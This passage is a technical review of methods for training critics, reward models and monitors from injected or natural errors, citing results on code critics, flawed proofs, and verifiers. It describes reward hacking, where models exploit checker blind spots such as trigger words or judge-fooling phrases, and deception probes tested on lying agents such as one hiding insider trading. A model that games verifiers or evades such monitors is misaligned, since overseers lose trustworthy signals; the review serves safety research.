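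Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could delete or edit, made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone and were about as thorough. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Raters preferred these joint critiques to critiques by people working alone 60 percent of the time.

The critics didn't clearly help contractors judge solutions to competition programming problems. The researchers sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard problems and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution in each pair, without running the code. Seeing a critique of each solution didn't significantly improve their choices.

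This test used natural errors that were hard for people to recognize, so it is closer to the intended use of a critic than the set of bugs that raters had already caught. But it is somewhat unfair to CriticGPT, because it used an early critic without the search. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they sampled many times to find the solutions but sampled only one critique of each.

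The code in these experiments was short, and none of the tests required the critic to look through several files. The researchers also didn't measure whether a model trained on ratings made with the critic's help writes better code, which was the purpose of the project. Errors in the critiques could bias the ratings and make that model worse. McAleese and colleagues suggested having models insert the bugs to make the bugs more like natural ones, and later researchers have tried this in games between an error writer and a critic.

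### Classifiers that predict tampering

To check whether the edits left obvious traces, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly at this, and accuracy rose steadily with model size. The edits therefore probably left no simple trace, though the larger models may have detected subtler ones.

The classifiers also poorly predicted which bugs the critics could find. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time. Saunders and colleagues had worried about the opposite problem, that a model may recognize a flawed answer but fail to explain the flaw. They found such a gap in their own models, and no clear sign that it closed as the models grew.

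The 54 percent isn't comparable to the classifier's accuracy, because a critic can make several comments and succeeds if one of them describes the bug, while a classifier gives a single score and loses accuracy if it flags correct code. Still, a developer who used only the classifier would have missed many bugs that the same family of models could describe.

### Critics trained on failed answers

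Several critics from 2025 learn from answers that models got wrong unintentionally instead of from inserted bugs, and an automatic check replaces the contractors.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a code critic called CTRL in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, writes a solution to a programming problem. The critic, which starts from the same model, comments on the solution without seeing any test results, and Qwen2.5-Coder then revises it. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised solution passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.

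During training, the critic writes several critiques of each solution. If $R_i$ is the reward for critique $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, training strengthens or weakens that critique in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If one of four critiques leads to a passing solution, it gets a value of 1.73 and the others each get −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, every value is zero and the critic learns nothing from that problem. Useful critiques are rare at first, so Xie and colleagues began by having the model write critiques with access to the test results, then trained it to write the same critiques without that access.

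The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, after one revision. All figures are percentages of all problems.

| Critic | Solved | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After the preparatory phase | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |

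Three rounds of critique and revision raised the share of problems solved to 15.15 percent. This result on competition code is better than CriticGPT's, but the task was different because a model revised the code and no person had to decide which solution was right.

CTRL became much better at prompting useful revisions, but reinforcement learning hardly changed how well it judged whether a solution was correct. Its average F1 score on this judgment was 68.6 percent after the preparatory phase and 69.1 percent at the end.

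*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why rewarding only the revised answer can have this effect. A critic that approves everything still earns the reward whenever the original answer was right. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model solved 66 percent of grade-school problems without a critic, so approving every answer would earn about two thirds of the possible reward. Critics trained only on this reward became too cautious. When the researchers added a reward for turning wrong answers into right ones, the critics became too aggressive and led the model to change more correct answers to wrong ones.

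Their solution was to train in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only when its verdict on the original answer is correct. In the second, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{revision}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

where each term is 1 for a correct revised answer or verdict and 0 otherwise, and a penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter critic's verdicts were right 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for a critic trained by CTRL's method. The share of problems solved after revision rose less, from 46.1 to 48.6 percent.

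*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison with injected errors. To develop its method, SCRIT, the researchers collected right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems from seven models. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote a critique and a corrected version of each solution, given a correct solution to the same problem. It kept only the critiques whose corrected solutions it judged to be sound. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-72B to write these critiques without the correct solution.

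They compared this with two other ways of making training data from the same problems and solutions. In one, Qwen2.5-72B critiqued the solutions without any help. In the other, it inserted a bug into a correct solution and then critiqued the result. The measure is how often the trained critic's correction led to the right answer:

| Training data | Right answer after correction |
|---|---|
| None | 53.0% |
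| Inserted bugs | 49.0% |
| Failed solutions, critiqued without help | 55.1% |
| Failed solutions, critiqued next to a correct one | 58.3% |

Training on inserted bugs made the model worse than no training, and adding more examples made it worse still. The researchers found that the bugs were simple and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. APRIL reports the same problem in Lean when a model was asked for interesting errors.

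This is strong evidence against having a model insert bugs without further checks, but weaker evidence against CriticGPT's method. For CriticGPT, people had to insert bugs that a critic missed, and Tang and colleagues didn't test bugs of that kind. People also ranked CriticGPT's critiques.

SCRIT's gains were also smallest on solutions that Qwen2.5-72B had written itself, the case that would matter most for a model checking its own work. On a mix of right and wrong solutions from that model, SCRIT's corrections led to the right answer 62.9 percent of the time, up from 61.7 percent before training. On a separate set of wrong solutions, the figure rose from 39.7 to 50.0 percent.

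CTRL, SCRIT and Critique-RL all depend on tests or known answers during training. McAleese and colleagues chose inserted bugs because they wanted a method for long, open-ended work that has neither. Failed answers now look like the better source of training data when a program can check the work. People would have to find the natural errors in an essay or a research plan, and inserted errors remain one of the few alternatives.

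### FindTheFlaws

Both kinds of error appear in *FindTheFlaws*, a group of five datasets for testing critics. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, planted the flaws in three of them:

- In Modified TheoremQA, GPT-4 inserted errors into expert solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance. The researchers reviewed and corrected the results, which left 95 flawed solutions.
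- In GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4 drafted misleading arguments for wrong answers to graduate-level science questions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, then revised 165 of the 198 drafts to make the errors subtler.
- In Python650, GPT-4 inserted bugs into programs that people had written. The researchers kept 325 that failed a test but that GPT-4 didn't recognize as flawed.

The flaws in Adversarial MedQA are natural. They come from GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions, mostly questions it got wrong. Practicing clinicians explained what was wrong with each answer.

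The fifth dataset, CELS, covers law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. It falls somewhere in between. Two models wrote arguments for both possible answers to each question. Nobody told them what mistakes to make, but half the arguments had to defend a wrong answer.

For the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues tested eight models released in 2024 and 2025. The table shows how often the best model named the same flaw as the experts. Another model judged whether the two descriptions matched.

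| Dataset | Source of the flaws | Flaws named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Planted by GPT-4, reviewed by people | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Planted by GPT-4, mostly revised by experts | 69% |
| Adversarial MedQA | Natural | 80% |
| CELS, surgery | Arguments for assigned answers | 82% |
| CELS, law | Arguments for assigned answers | 82% |
| CELS, Lojban | Arguments for assigned answers | 87% |

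The planted flaws weren't consistently easier to name than the others. The hardest to name were those that experts had revised to fool people, but the datasets also differ in subject, which may be part of the reason. The experts' descriptions are also an imperfect standard. Even when a model could see both the correct and the flawed solution, its description of the first error in GPQA Diamond Plus matched the experts' only 79 percent of the time.

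GPT-4 missed every inserted bug in Python650, but the best of the newer models separated flawed from correct programs almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. Because bugs that are hard for one critic can quickly become easy for another, a developer who selects the bugs a current critic misses has to repeat the selection as critics improve.

The models did much worse on explanations of the same programs. GPT-4 had written arguments for and against each program, and some reached the right verdict for a wrong reason, for example by blaming a bug on a line that was fine. The best model identified the mistake in 40 percent of these arguments, and human programmers in 26 percent. The programmers often disagreed about what the mistake was, so some cases may have no single right answer.

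## Reward models trained on corrupted solutions

To build training data for a reward model, developers usually have several language models answer each question and a stronger model score the answers. The highest-scoring answer becomes the positive example. In UltraFeedback, a popular collection of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, the negative example is chosen at random from the other three answers. It may be as good as the positive, in which case the reward model learns nothing useful from the pair.

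*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao et al., 2025) corrupted the good answer instead. The language model that was to be trained rewrote each good answer to include a given type of error: a wrong fact or calculation, a flawed argument, or invented information. Qwen2.5-72B found logic errors in about 46,000 of the answers rewritten to contain one, compared with 11,000 of UltraFeedback's original negatives.

They didn't train a separate reward model. Their training method, KTO, treats the language model as its own reward model, with the reward

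$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model's current probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability before training. If training halves the probability of a corrupted answer, that answer's reward is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The table shows average scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge and truthfulness.

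| Model | Before training | UltraFeedback's negatives | Corrupted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 |

Two of the seven scores in each average come from the same truthfulness test, TruthfulQA. Without those two, Llama's average falls from 62.6 to 61.0 after training, so its whole gain was in truthfulness. Qwen2.5-7B still improves, from 69.7 to 72.0, mainly because it solved more competition problems.

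Most of the benefit for Qwen2.5-7B came from including an error of any type. Its average was 68.5 when the rewriting prompt named no type of error, and 70.2 with a mixture of the three types. The average rose from 66.4 with minor errors to 68.5 with major ones, but answers that were almost entirely wrong gave 64.4, no better than skipping the training. Such answers are probably too easy to tell from good ones.

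These tests measure what the model writes. They don't show whether it became better at finding errors in other work.

Self-Taught Evaluators, a method from 2024, produces wrong answers by altering the question. For example, the original question might be how many primes there are below 50, and the altered one how many there are below 60. A careful answer to the altered question (17) is a wrong answer to the original (15). Because the answer hasn't been edited, it has no mismatched steps or traces of rewriting. But all the wrong answers made this way have the same kind of flaw, since they answer a different question. A detector could learn to compare the answer with the question and never check the reasoning.

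### Corrupted chains of logic

To train process reward models, Chi and Wang corrupted chains of formal logic, where a program can check every step. Their method has five stages:

1. A program works backward from a conclusion to build a chain of simple deductions, and a prover confirms that each one follows.
2. The program picks a step and an error that fits the rule used there. If the rule is that exactly one of A and B is true, and A is false, the correct conclusion is that B is true. The corrupted step treats the rule as saying that A and B have the same value, and concludes that B is false.
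3. The prover tests whether the corrupted conclusion follows from the earlier steps anyway. If it does, the program discards the example.
4. The prover recomputes all the later steps from the corrupted conclusion.
5. A language model turns both chains into prose, using the same characters and background for each, so that they differ mainly in their reasoning.

The third stage can't handle errors that lead to a true conclusion. In one example, the correct chain establishes that a baker called Monkey Buns makes animal-shaped pastries, then uses this to conclude that baking brings him joy. The corrupted chain leaves out the pastries and goes straight to the claim that baking brings him joy, but it still ends with the correct conclusion that he never took over the family bakery. For errors like this, the program checks the order and direction of the steps instead.

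Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 of these examples. The original version of each model then wrote eight answers to every question in seven logic benchmarks. The trained version scored each answer by its weakest step and picked the highest-scoring one.

| Method of choosing | Llama's answers | Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best rival model | 0.575 | 0.610 |
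| Model trained on corrupted chains | 0.591 | 0.615 |

Training on corrupted chains clearly improved on the untrained models, but models trained on other step-by-step data came close, especially for Qwen. That other data was mostly mathematics, so the corrupted chains also had the advantage of being closer to the test questions.

A majority vote may have done better still on Llama's answers. Chi and Wang give its average as 0.574, but their scores for the seven benchmarks average 0.609, which is higher than the trained model's 0.591. At least one of those scores must be wrong, because the vote scored 0.720 on questions about time, although only 0.604 of those questions had a correct answer among the eight. For Qwen, the figures are consistent, and the trained model beat the vote by 0.615 to 0.540.

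### Transfer to mathematical errors

The answers in those logic tests contain natural errors, but choosing the best of eight doesn't require finding them. ProcessBench does require it, giving a detector credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the first error, and for a sound one only if it flags nothing. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the detector's accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a detector that passes almost everything scores badly. For example, the Math-Shepherd detector passed 91.7 percent of the sound grade-school solutions but located the first error in only 32.4 percent of the flawed ones, for an F1 score of 47.9.

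Llama-3.1-8B's average F1 score rose from 4.1 before training on the corrupted chains to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. Chi and Wang call this a weak signal of transfer, which seems right. The untrained model could barely do the task, and some of the improvement may come from learning to score steps at all. Training on the same number of natural errors, or on the same chains with shuffled labels, would have helped separate that effect from transfer.

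The score is also far below those of detectors trained on natural errors. Xie and colleagues compared several of these and trained their own on 128,000 solutions written by language models. With labels from continuations, their detector scored 30.4. They then had a language model identify continuations that had succeeded only by correcting an earlier mistake, which raised the score to 44.3. Revising labels that strongly conflicted with the detector's predictions raised it to 57.4.

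*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a fifth of the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues, along with many more solutions labeled only as right or wrong overall.

| Training data | Examples | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted logic chains (Chi and Wang) | 20,000 | 19.2 |
| Continuation labels (RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B) | 253,000 | 26.6 |
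| Continuation labels (RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B) | 273,000 | 28.4 |
| Continuation labels (Math-Shepherd) | 445,000 | 31.5 |
| Corrected continuation labels (Xie and colleagues) | 128,000 | 57.4 |
| Some human labels, many outcome labels (Gan and colleagues) | Not comparable | 65.8 |
| Filtered continuation labels (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 1,500,000 | 73.5 |

The detectors started from different models, which strongly affects their scores. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 74.3 in the LeanPRM experiments before any training as a reward model. The fairest comparison for the corrupted chains is with the two RLHFlow detectors, which are the same size as Llama-3.1-8B. Those scored 7 to 9 points higher, but with more than 12 times as many examples, all from mathematics. The logic chains therefore did reasonably well given how few there were, though the later rows suggest that better labels on natural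 errors help much more.

The mix of errors probably limited the transfer, since 36 percent of the training examples misused "exactly one of these is true", a rule that seldom comes up in school mathematics. The labels are also stricter, because Chi and Wang count a step as an error if it correctly repeats something already established, while the target in ProcessBench, according to *GPRM* (2026), is the earliest critical error.

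The corrupted chains also never recover from their errors, because the prover builds every later step on the false conclusion. Language models often notice a mistake and fix it. To allow for this, Gan and colleagues estimate two probabilities for every step: $\alpha_t$, that it breaks reasoning that was valid, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs reasoning that wasn't. The probability that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is

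$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

If the probability has fallen to 0.2 and the next step has $\alpha_t = 0.05$ and $\beta_t = 0.9$, the probability rises to 0.91. Setting $\beta_t$ to zero lowered the ProcessBench score only from 65.8 to 64.5, which makes sense because the benchmark stops at the first error. Reinforcement learning results with the detector dropped more, from 65.4 to 63.2. A developer who injects errors could cover solutions that recover from a mistake by adding a later step that finds and corrects it.

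### Rewriting one step of a solution

In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) used corrupted solutions to train Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, to check solutions like its own. Whenever Qwen3-VL reached a correct answer during training, a stronger language model could rewrite exactly one step of its solution and leave the rest unchanged. Qwen3-VL then learned to find the altered step and to pick the correct version from the two. Li and colleagues preferred this to using failed solutions because a failed solution may contain several errors that affect one another.

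A program confirmed that one step had changed and that the solution was still readable. The paper doesn't describe any check that the new step was wrong, so some of the labels may be false. The later steps still follow from the original step, which makes the altered one easier to find.

The rewritten solutions were one part of a larger method that mainly rewards steps matching the results in a reference solution. With the whole method, the 4-billion-parameter model's average on four benchmarks rose from 60.3 to 64.4. Without the rewritten solutions it reached 63.0, so they account for about 1.4 points. Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and a gap this small could be chance. They also didn't replace the rewritten solutions with an equal amount of other data, so the model trained without them had less training data. The benchmarks measure whether the model's answers are correct,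 not how well it finds errors.

### Testing reward models on flawed proofs

Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so a proof that fails at the last line gets the same score of zero as nonsense. A learned reward model could distinguish the two if it could judge proofs reliably.

*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs correct Lean proofs of competition problems with flawed ones. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the flawed proofs in five ways, with 50 pairs for each. Only the first way corrupts a correct proof, for example by using the wrong one of two similar assumptions. The second uses natural errors, taking failed proofs from specialist proving models and adding comments that defend the faulty reasoning. In the other three, Claude wrote a proof with a typical mistake from scratch, a long and impressive-looking wrong proof, or a Python program where the task required Lean.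 All the flawed Lean proofs failed when checked in Lean, which can't check the Python programs.

A model succeeded only if it preferred the correct proof when the two proofs were shown in either order, so guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of a general model, a model trained to judge answers and a model trained to write proofs.

| Flawed proof | Claude Opus 4.5 | CompassJudger-14B | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B |
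|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to a correct proof | 46 | 28 | 16 |
| Failed proof with added comments | 52 | 34 | 24 |
| Typical mistake, written from scratch | 50 | 12 | 20 |
| Long wrong proof | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| Python program | 72 | 100 | 48 |

CompassJudger could get its perfect score on Python just by recognizing the wrong language. On long wrong proofs it did far worse than guessing, which suggests it chose them for their length and apparent sophistication. DeepSeek-Prover mostly chose whichever proof came first. It was right 95 percent of the time when the correct proof came first, and 10 percent of the time when it didn't.

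Claude had more trouble with its own small edits than with its long wrong proofs. It also found the small edits slightly harder than the natural errors, but the difference was only three pairs, with 50 pairs of each kind. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. Ulusan and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the flawed proofs or test whether a higher benchmark score leads to better training results.

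### When a model trains against the detector

All the tests so far use a fixed set of solutions, but in reinforcement learning the solutions change in response to the detector. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more common. If the detector misses some kind of error, answers with that error score well, so the model produces more of them.

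Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are sound, 39 percent contain a slip, and 1 percent contain a flaw that the detector never flags. The detector catches 95 percent of the slips and wrongly rejects 5 percent of the sound answers, so it has a high recall of about 93 percent. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the rate at which the detector accepts it, then rescales the shares to total 100 percent. The slips disappear almost at once. But the detector accepts all the answers with the unflagged flaw and only 95 percent of the sound ones, so the share of flawed answers slowly grows. After 80 rounds they make up half of all answers, and the detector catches none of the remaining errors.

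Real training is messier than this, but a detector trained on injected errors is likely to have such blind spots, especially for flaws that no corruption operator produces.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied how a faulty checker affects training. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always determine the right answer, and made the program give wrong verdicts in controlled ways.

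Random mistakes by the checker mostly slowed training. Rejecting correct answers for a consistent reason had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. When the checker rejected everything in English, one model switched to Chinese, and the other wrote answers whose language the identification software got wrong.

Accepting wrong answers for a consistent reason did lasting damage. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but it stopped improving early. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a program, followed by an invented output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports final accuracy of 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6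 percent with a perfect checker.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by whether the trigger (here, the word) tends to appear in correct answers. If $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain trigger $t$, they calculate

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

where $A^*(y)$ compares answer $y$ with the model's other answers to the same question, using the same formula as CTRL's training but a perfect checker's verdicts. Suppose one of four answers is correct. If the trigger appears in that answer and one wrong one, $C(t)$ is 0.58. If it appears only in two wrong answers, $C(t)$ is −0.58.

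When a trigger was common at the start and had a negative value, rewarding it destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Common triggers with a positive value usually just stopped improvement early. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before they did harm.

The checker's initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the training results. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. Egashira and colleagues then had it accept wrong answers on only one side. It accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the results were worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

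These experiments used simple arithmetic and deliberately planted faults, but Gupta and Joshi found the same pattern in a survey of 58 studies. They conclude that the harm from a verifier's mistake depends less on how often it happens than on whether the model can find and repeat it. For random mistakes, they give a simple measure of the damage. If a verifier accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

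$$J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

A verifier that accepts 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of correct ones has $J = 0.6$, so a model trained with it learns more slowly but still in the right direction. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, their model still solved 72 percent of a set of competition problems, compared with 76 percent with correct rewards. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues trained a model against a judge that tended to accept answers beginning with certain phrases, and 94 percent of the model's outputs came to consist of little more than "Thought Process:".

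The formula can make a reward model look safer than it is when developers test it on corrupted answers. In one test that Gupta and Joshi mention, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2 percent of the corrupted answers and rejected 39 percent of the correct ones. That gives $J = 0.59$, which looks safe enough, but the 2 percent applies only to the errors that somebody thought to inject, and training would push a model toward any others that the reward model accepts.

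Process reward models have the same weakness. In one experiment, Tiwari and colleagues trained a model against a process reward model and then rephrased its answers without changing their content. Rephrasing removed 43 percent of the gain in reward, which means that much of what the model had learned was style. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a process reward model to score whole answers, a small model's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71 to 31 percent.

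A reward model trained on human labels may still harm the model it helps train. Gan and colleagues trained one model only on whether its final answers were correct, which raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 59.2 to 63.0. They then added a standard process reward model trained on human step labels, using it only for questions where every attempt had failed, and the average fell to 59.0. When they used their own detector instead, the average rose to 65.4.

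A perfect checker can limit the damage if a developer is able to use one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues found that using one on every tenth training step let a model that would have stopped improving reach nearly its full performance. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using one on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger, but alongside correct reasoning.

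Another defence is to find the mistakes the detector accepts and add them to its training data, which is an idea behind adversarially trained process reward models. Li, Wu and Liu, whose work is also in Gupta and Joshi's survey, searched for short phrases that made a judge approve wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other phrases that made the retrained judges accept between 9 and 31 percent of wrong answers.

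## Monitors trained on staged failures and lies

AI agents complete long tasks in many steps, such as searching the web, writing code and passing results to each other. When a run fails, a monitor has to find the step where it went wrong. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that gave the wrong answer when identifying the region with the highest infant formula sales. The web-browsing agent had fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but this only became evident at step 11. The language model Qwen3-8B attributed the failure to a coding error at step 6.

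Labeling such failures by hand is slow. Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs that people have annotated, has only 184 of them. Developers can make many more by injecting faults into runs that succeeded:

1. They choose one step of a successful run.
2. A language model replaces the agent's action at that step with a faulty one, for example by making a function return nothing.
3. The agents continue from there.
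4. If the run now fails, the developers keep it and label the altered step and the agent responsible.

This resembles changing a step of a solution and recomputing the rest. Unlike the corrupted written plans described earlier, these runs failed, so the developers know the fault mattered. The label can still be wrong if the agents' outputs vary from run to run, because the second run may fail for an unrelated reason.

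### AgenTracer and AEGIS

AgenTracer's dataset has about 2,500 labeled failures from six multi-agent systems, covering coding, mathematics and general tasks. Some failures came from injected faults and others occurred naturally. To label a natural failure, a language model that knew the right answer corrected one step at a time, starting from the first, and the agents reran the rest of the task. The first step whose correction led to success was labeled as the error. This may sometimes place the error too early, since a hint added at a sound step could also lead the agents to succeed.

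Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on this data. If the true step and agent are $t^*$ and $i^*$, and the model names $\hat t$ and $\hat\imath$, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-(\hat t-t^*)^2/2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(\hat\imath=i^*)$$

An answer that names the right agent earns 0.80 if it misses the step by one and 0.57 if it misses by two. The table shows percent accuracy on Who&When when the models weren't given the correct answer to the task. The benchmark has one set of runs from a hand-designed system and another from automatically designed systems.

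| Model | Hand-designed: agent | Hand-designed: step | Automatic: agent | Automatic: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 39.5 | 3.5 | 60.3 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on AgenTracer's data | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0 | 19.0 | 51.1 | 38.8 |

Nobody planted these failures, so the improvement in finding the step is real progress on natural errors. The trained model's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is less impressive, because the hand-designed set has only 58 runs and the difference between 20.7 and 19.0 percent is one correct answer. The paper doesn't train on injected and natural failures separately, so the improvement may have come mostly from the natural ones.

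In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained only on injected failures, which makes their results easier to interpret. Their dataset, AEGIS, has 9,533 failed runs with an average of 2.6 injected errors each. To inject an error, a language model either altered what an agent read or replaced what the agent wrote. The errors followed a list of 14 types that other researchers had drawn from more than 150 natural failures. The agents ran without randomness so that any new failure came from the injection. Between 34 and 77 percent of injection attempts caused a failure, depending on the system.

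The labels identify the faulty agents and their types of error, but not the step where the error occurred. Kong and colleagues trained several models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the labels, and by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct diagnoses. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the faulty agents.

| Model | Training | Injected failures (AEGIS) | Natural failures (Who&When) |
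|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 27.6 | 40.9 |
| | Supervised | 60.0 | 43.5 |
| | Reinforcement | 35.4 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| | Supervised | 76.5 | 51.1 |
| | Reinforcement | 49.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| | Supervised | 64.8 | 45.5 |
| | Reinforcement | 45.9 | 50.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 41 points on injected failures but by only 1 point on natural ones. For all three models, it scored best on injected failures, but reinforcement learning scored best on natural ones. A developer who tested only on injected failures would therefore have chosen a method that does worse on natural ones.

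The number of agents at fault may explain part of the gap. In one of the systems, MacNet, the injections targeted an average of 3.6 of the 4 agents. A model that blamed all four would have 90 percent precision and perfect recall, for an F1 score of about 95. Each failure in Who&When has a single responsible agent, so blaming every agent there would give low precision.

Kong and colleagues also found that further supervised training kept improving the score on injected failures, while the score on natural ones peaked after two passes through the data. They attribute this to the model learning the style of the synthetic data. They stopped at two passes because of this result, which slightly inflates the supervised scores on Who&When.

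They had checked for realism themselves by turning each run into a vector with a small text model, and the injected and natural runs overlapped heavily. But a general-purpose text model may not represent the traces that a detector learns during training. Training a classifier to tell the two kinds of run apart would have been a stricter test.

### Probes trained on instructed lies

Lies are harder to stage than faulty steps, because the same sentence can be a lie from one model and an honest mistake from another. Most researchers in this area count a false statement as a lie only if the model believes the opposite. The simplest way to get a lie is to ask a model a question it can answer and tell it to lie. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes an early detector trained this way, with prompts such as "Lie when answering the following question". After a suspected lie, the detector asks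 the model a series of unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks for a pattern in the answers.

Other detectors read the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. A linear probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results. If $h_t$ is the vector of activations at word $t$ of an answer with $T$ words, the answer's score is

$$s=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(w\cdot h_t+b)$$

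where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such a probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the training data paired instructions to be honest or deceptive with simple factual statements. Goldowsky-Dill's team cut off the last five words of each statement and trained the probe on the activations just before the cut. They set the threshold so that about 1 percent of ordinary chat answers would trigger an alarm.

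They tested the probe on lies that nobody had directly requested, such as those of a simulated trading agent that hides its insider trading from its boss. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using scores for single words instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive answers caught on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96 to 73 percent.

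### Why an instructed lie may be different

A model told to lie is also following an instruction, so a probe trained on such lies may learn to detect obedience, or the instruction itself, instead of dishonesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, and many strongly tracked whether the model was following instructions or how likely its answer was. The wording of the instruction also affects how well a probe performs. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of system prompt explained 71 percent of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes.

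Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give several other reasons why a staged lie may not involve any intent to deceive:

- The model may treat the scenario as fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, cast as a guard hiding a security breach from the US president, described its own posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue.
- The prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, it was very hard to talk out of this. Its claim to be Qwen may therefore have been sincere.
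- The false answer may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice needn't be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be reconciling conflicting demands. Asked to help make a biological weapon by choosing one letter from a list, Gemma 3 often chose a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so deliberately.

The most worrying lies would come from a model that chooses what to say for its effect on the listener's beliefs. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as this kind of deception. Without such examples, it's hard to know whether a detector trained on instructed lies would also work on this kind.

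### Tests on lies told without an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B. For the spontaneous lies, the scenario gave the model a reason to deceive but didn't tell it to. Probes trained on instructed lies had a balanced accuracy of 89 percent on spontaneous ones, compared with 93 percent for probes trained on spontaneous lies. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98 percent accurate on instructed ones.

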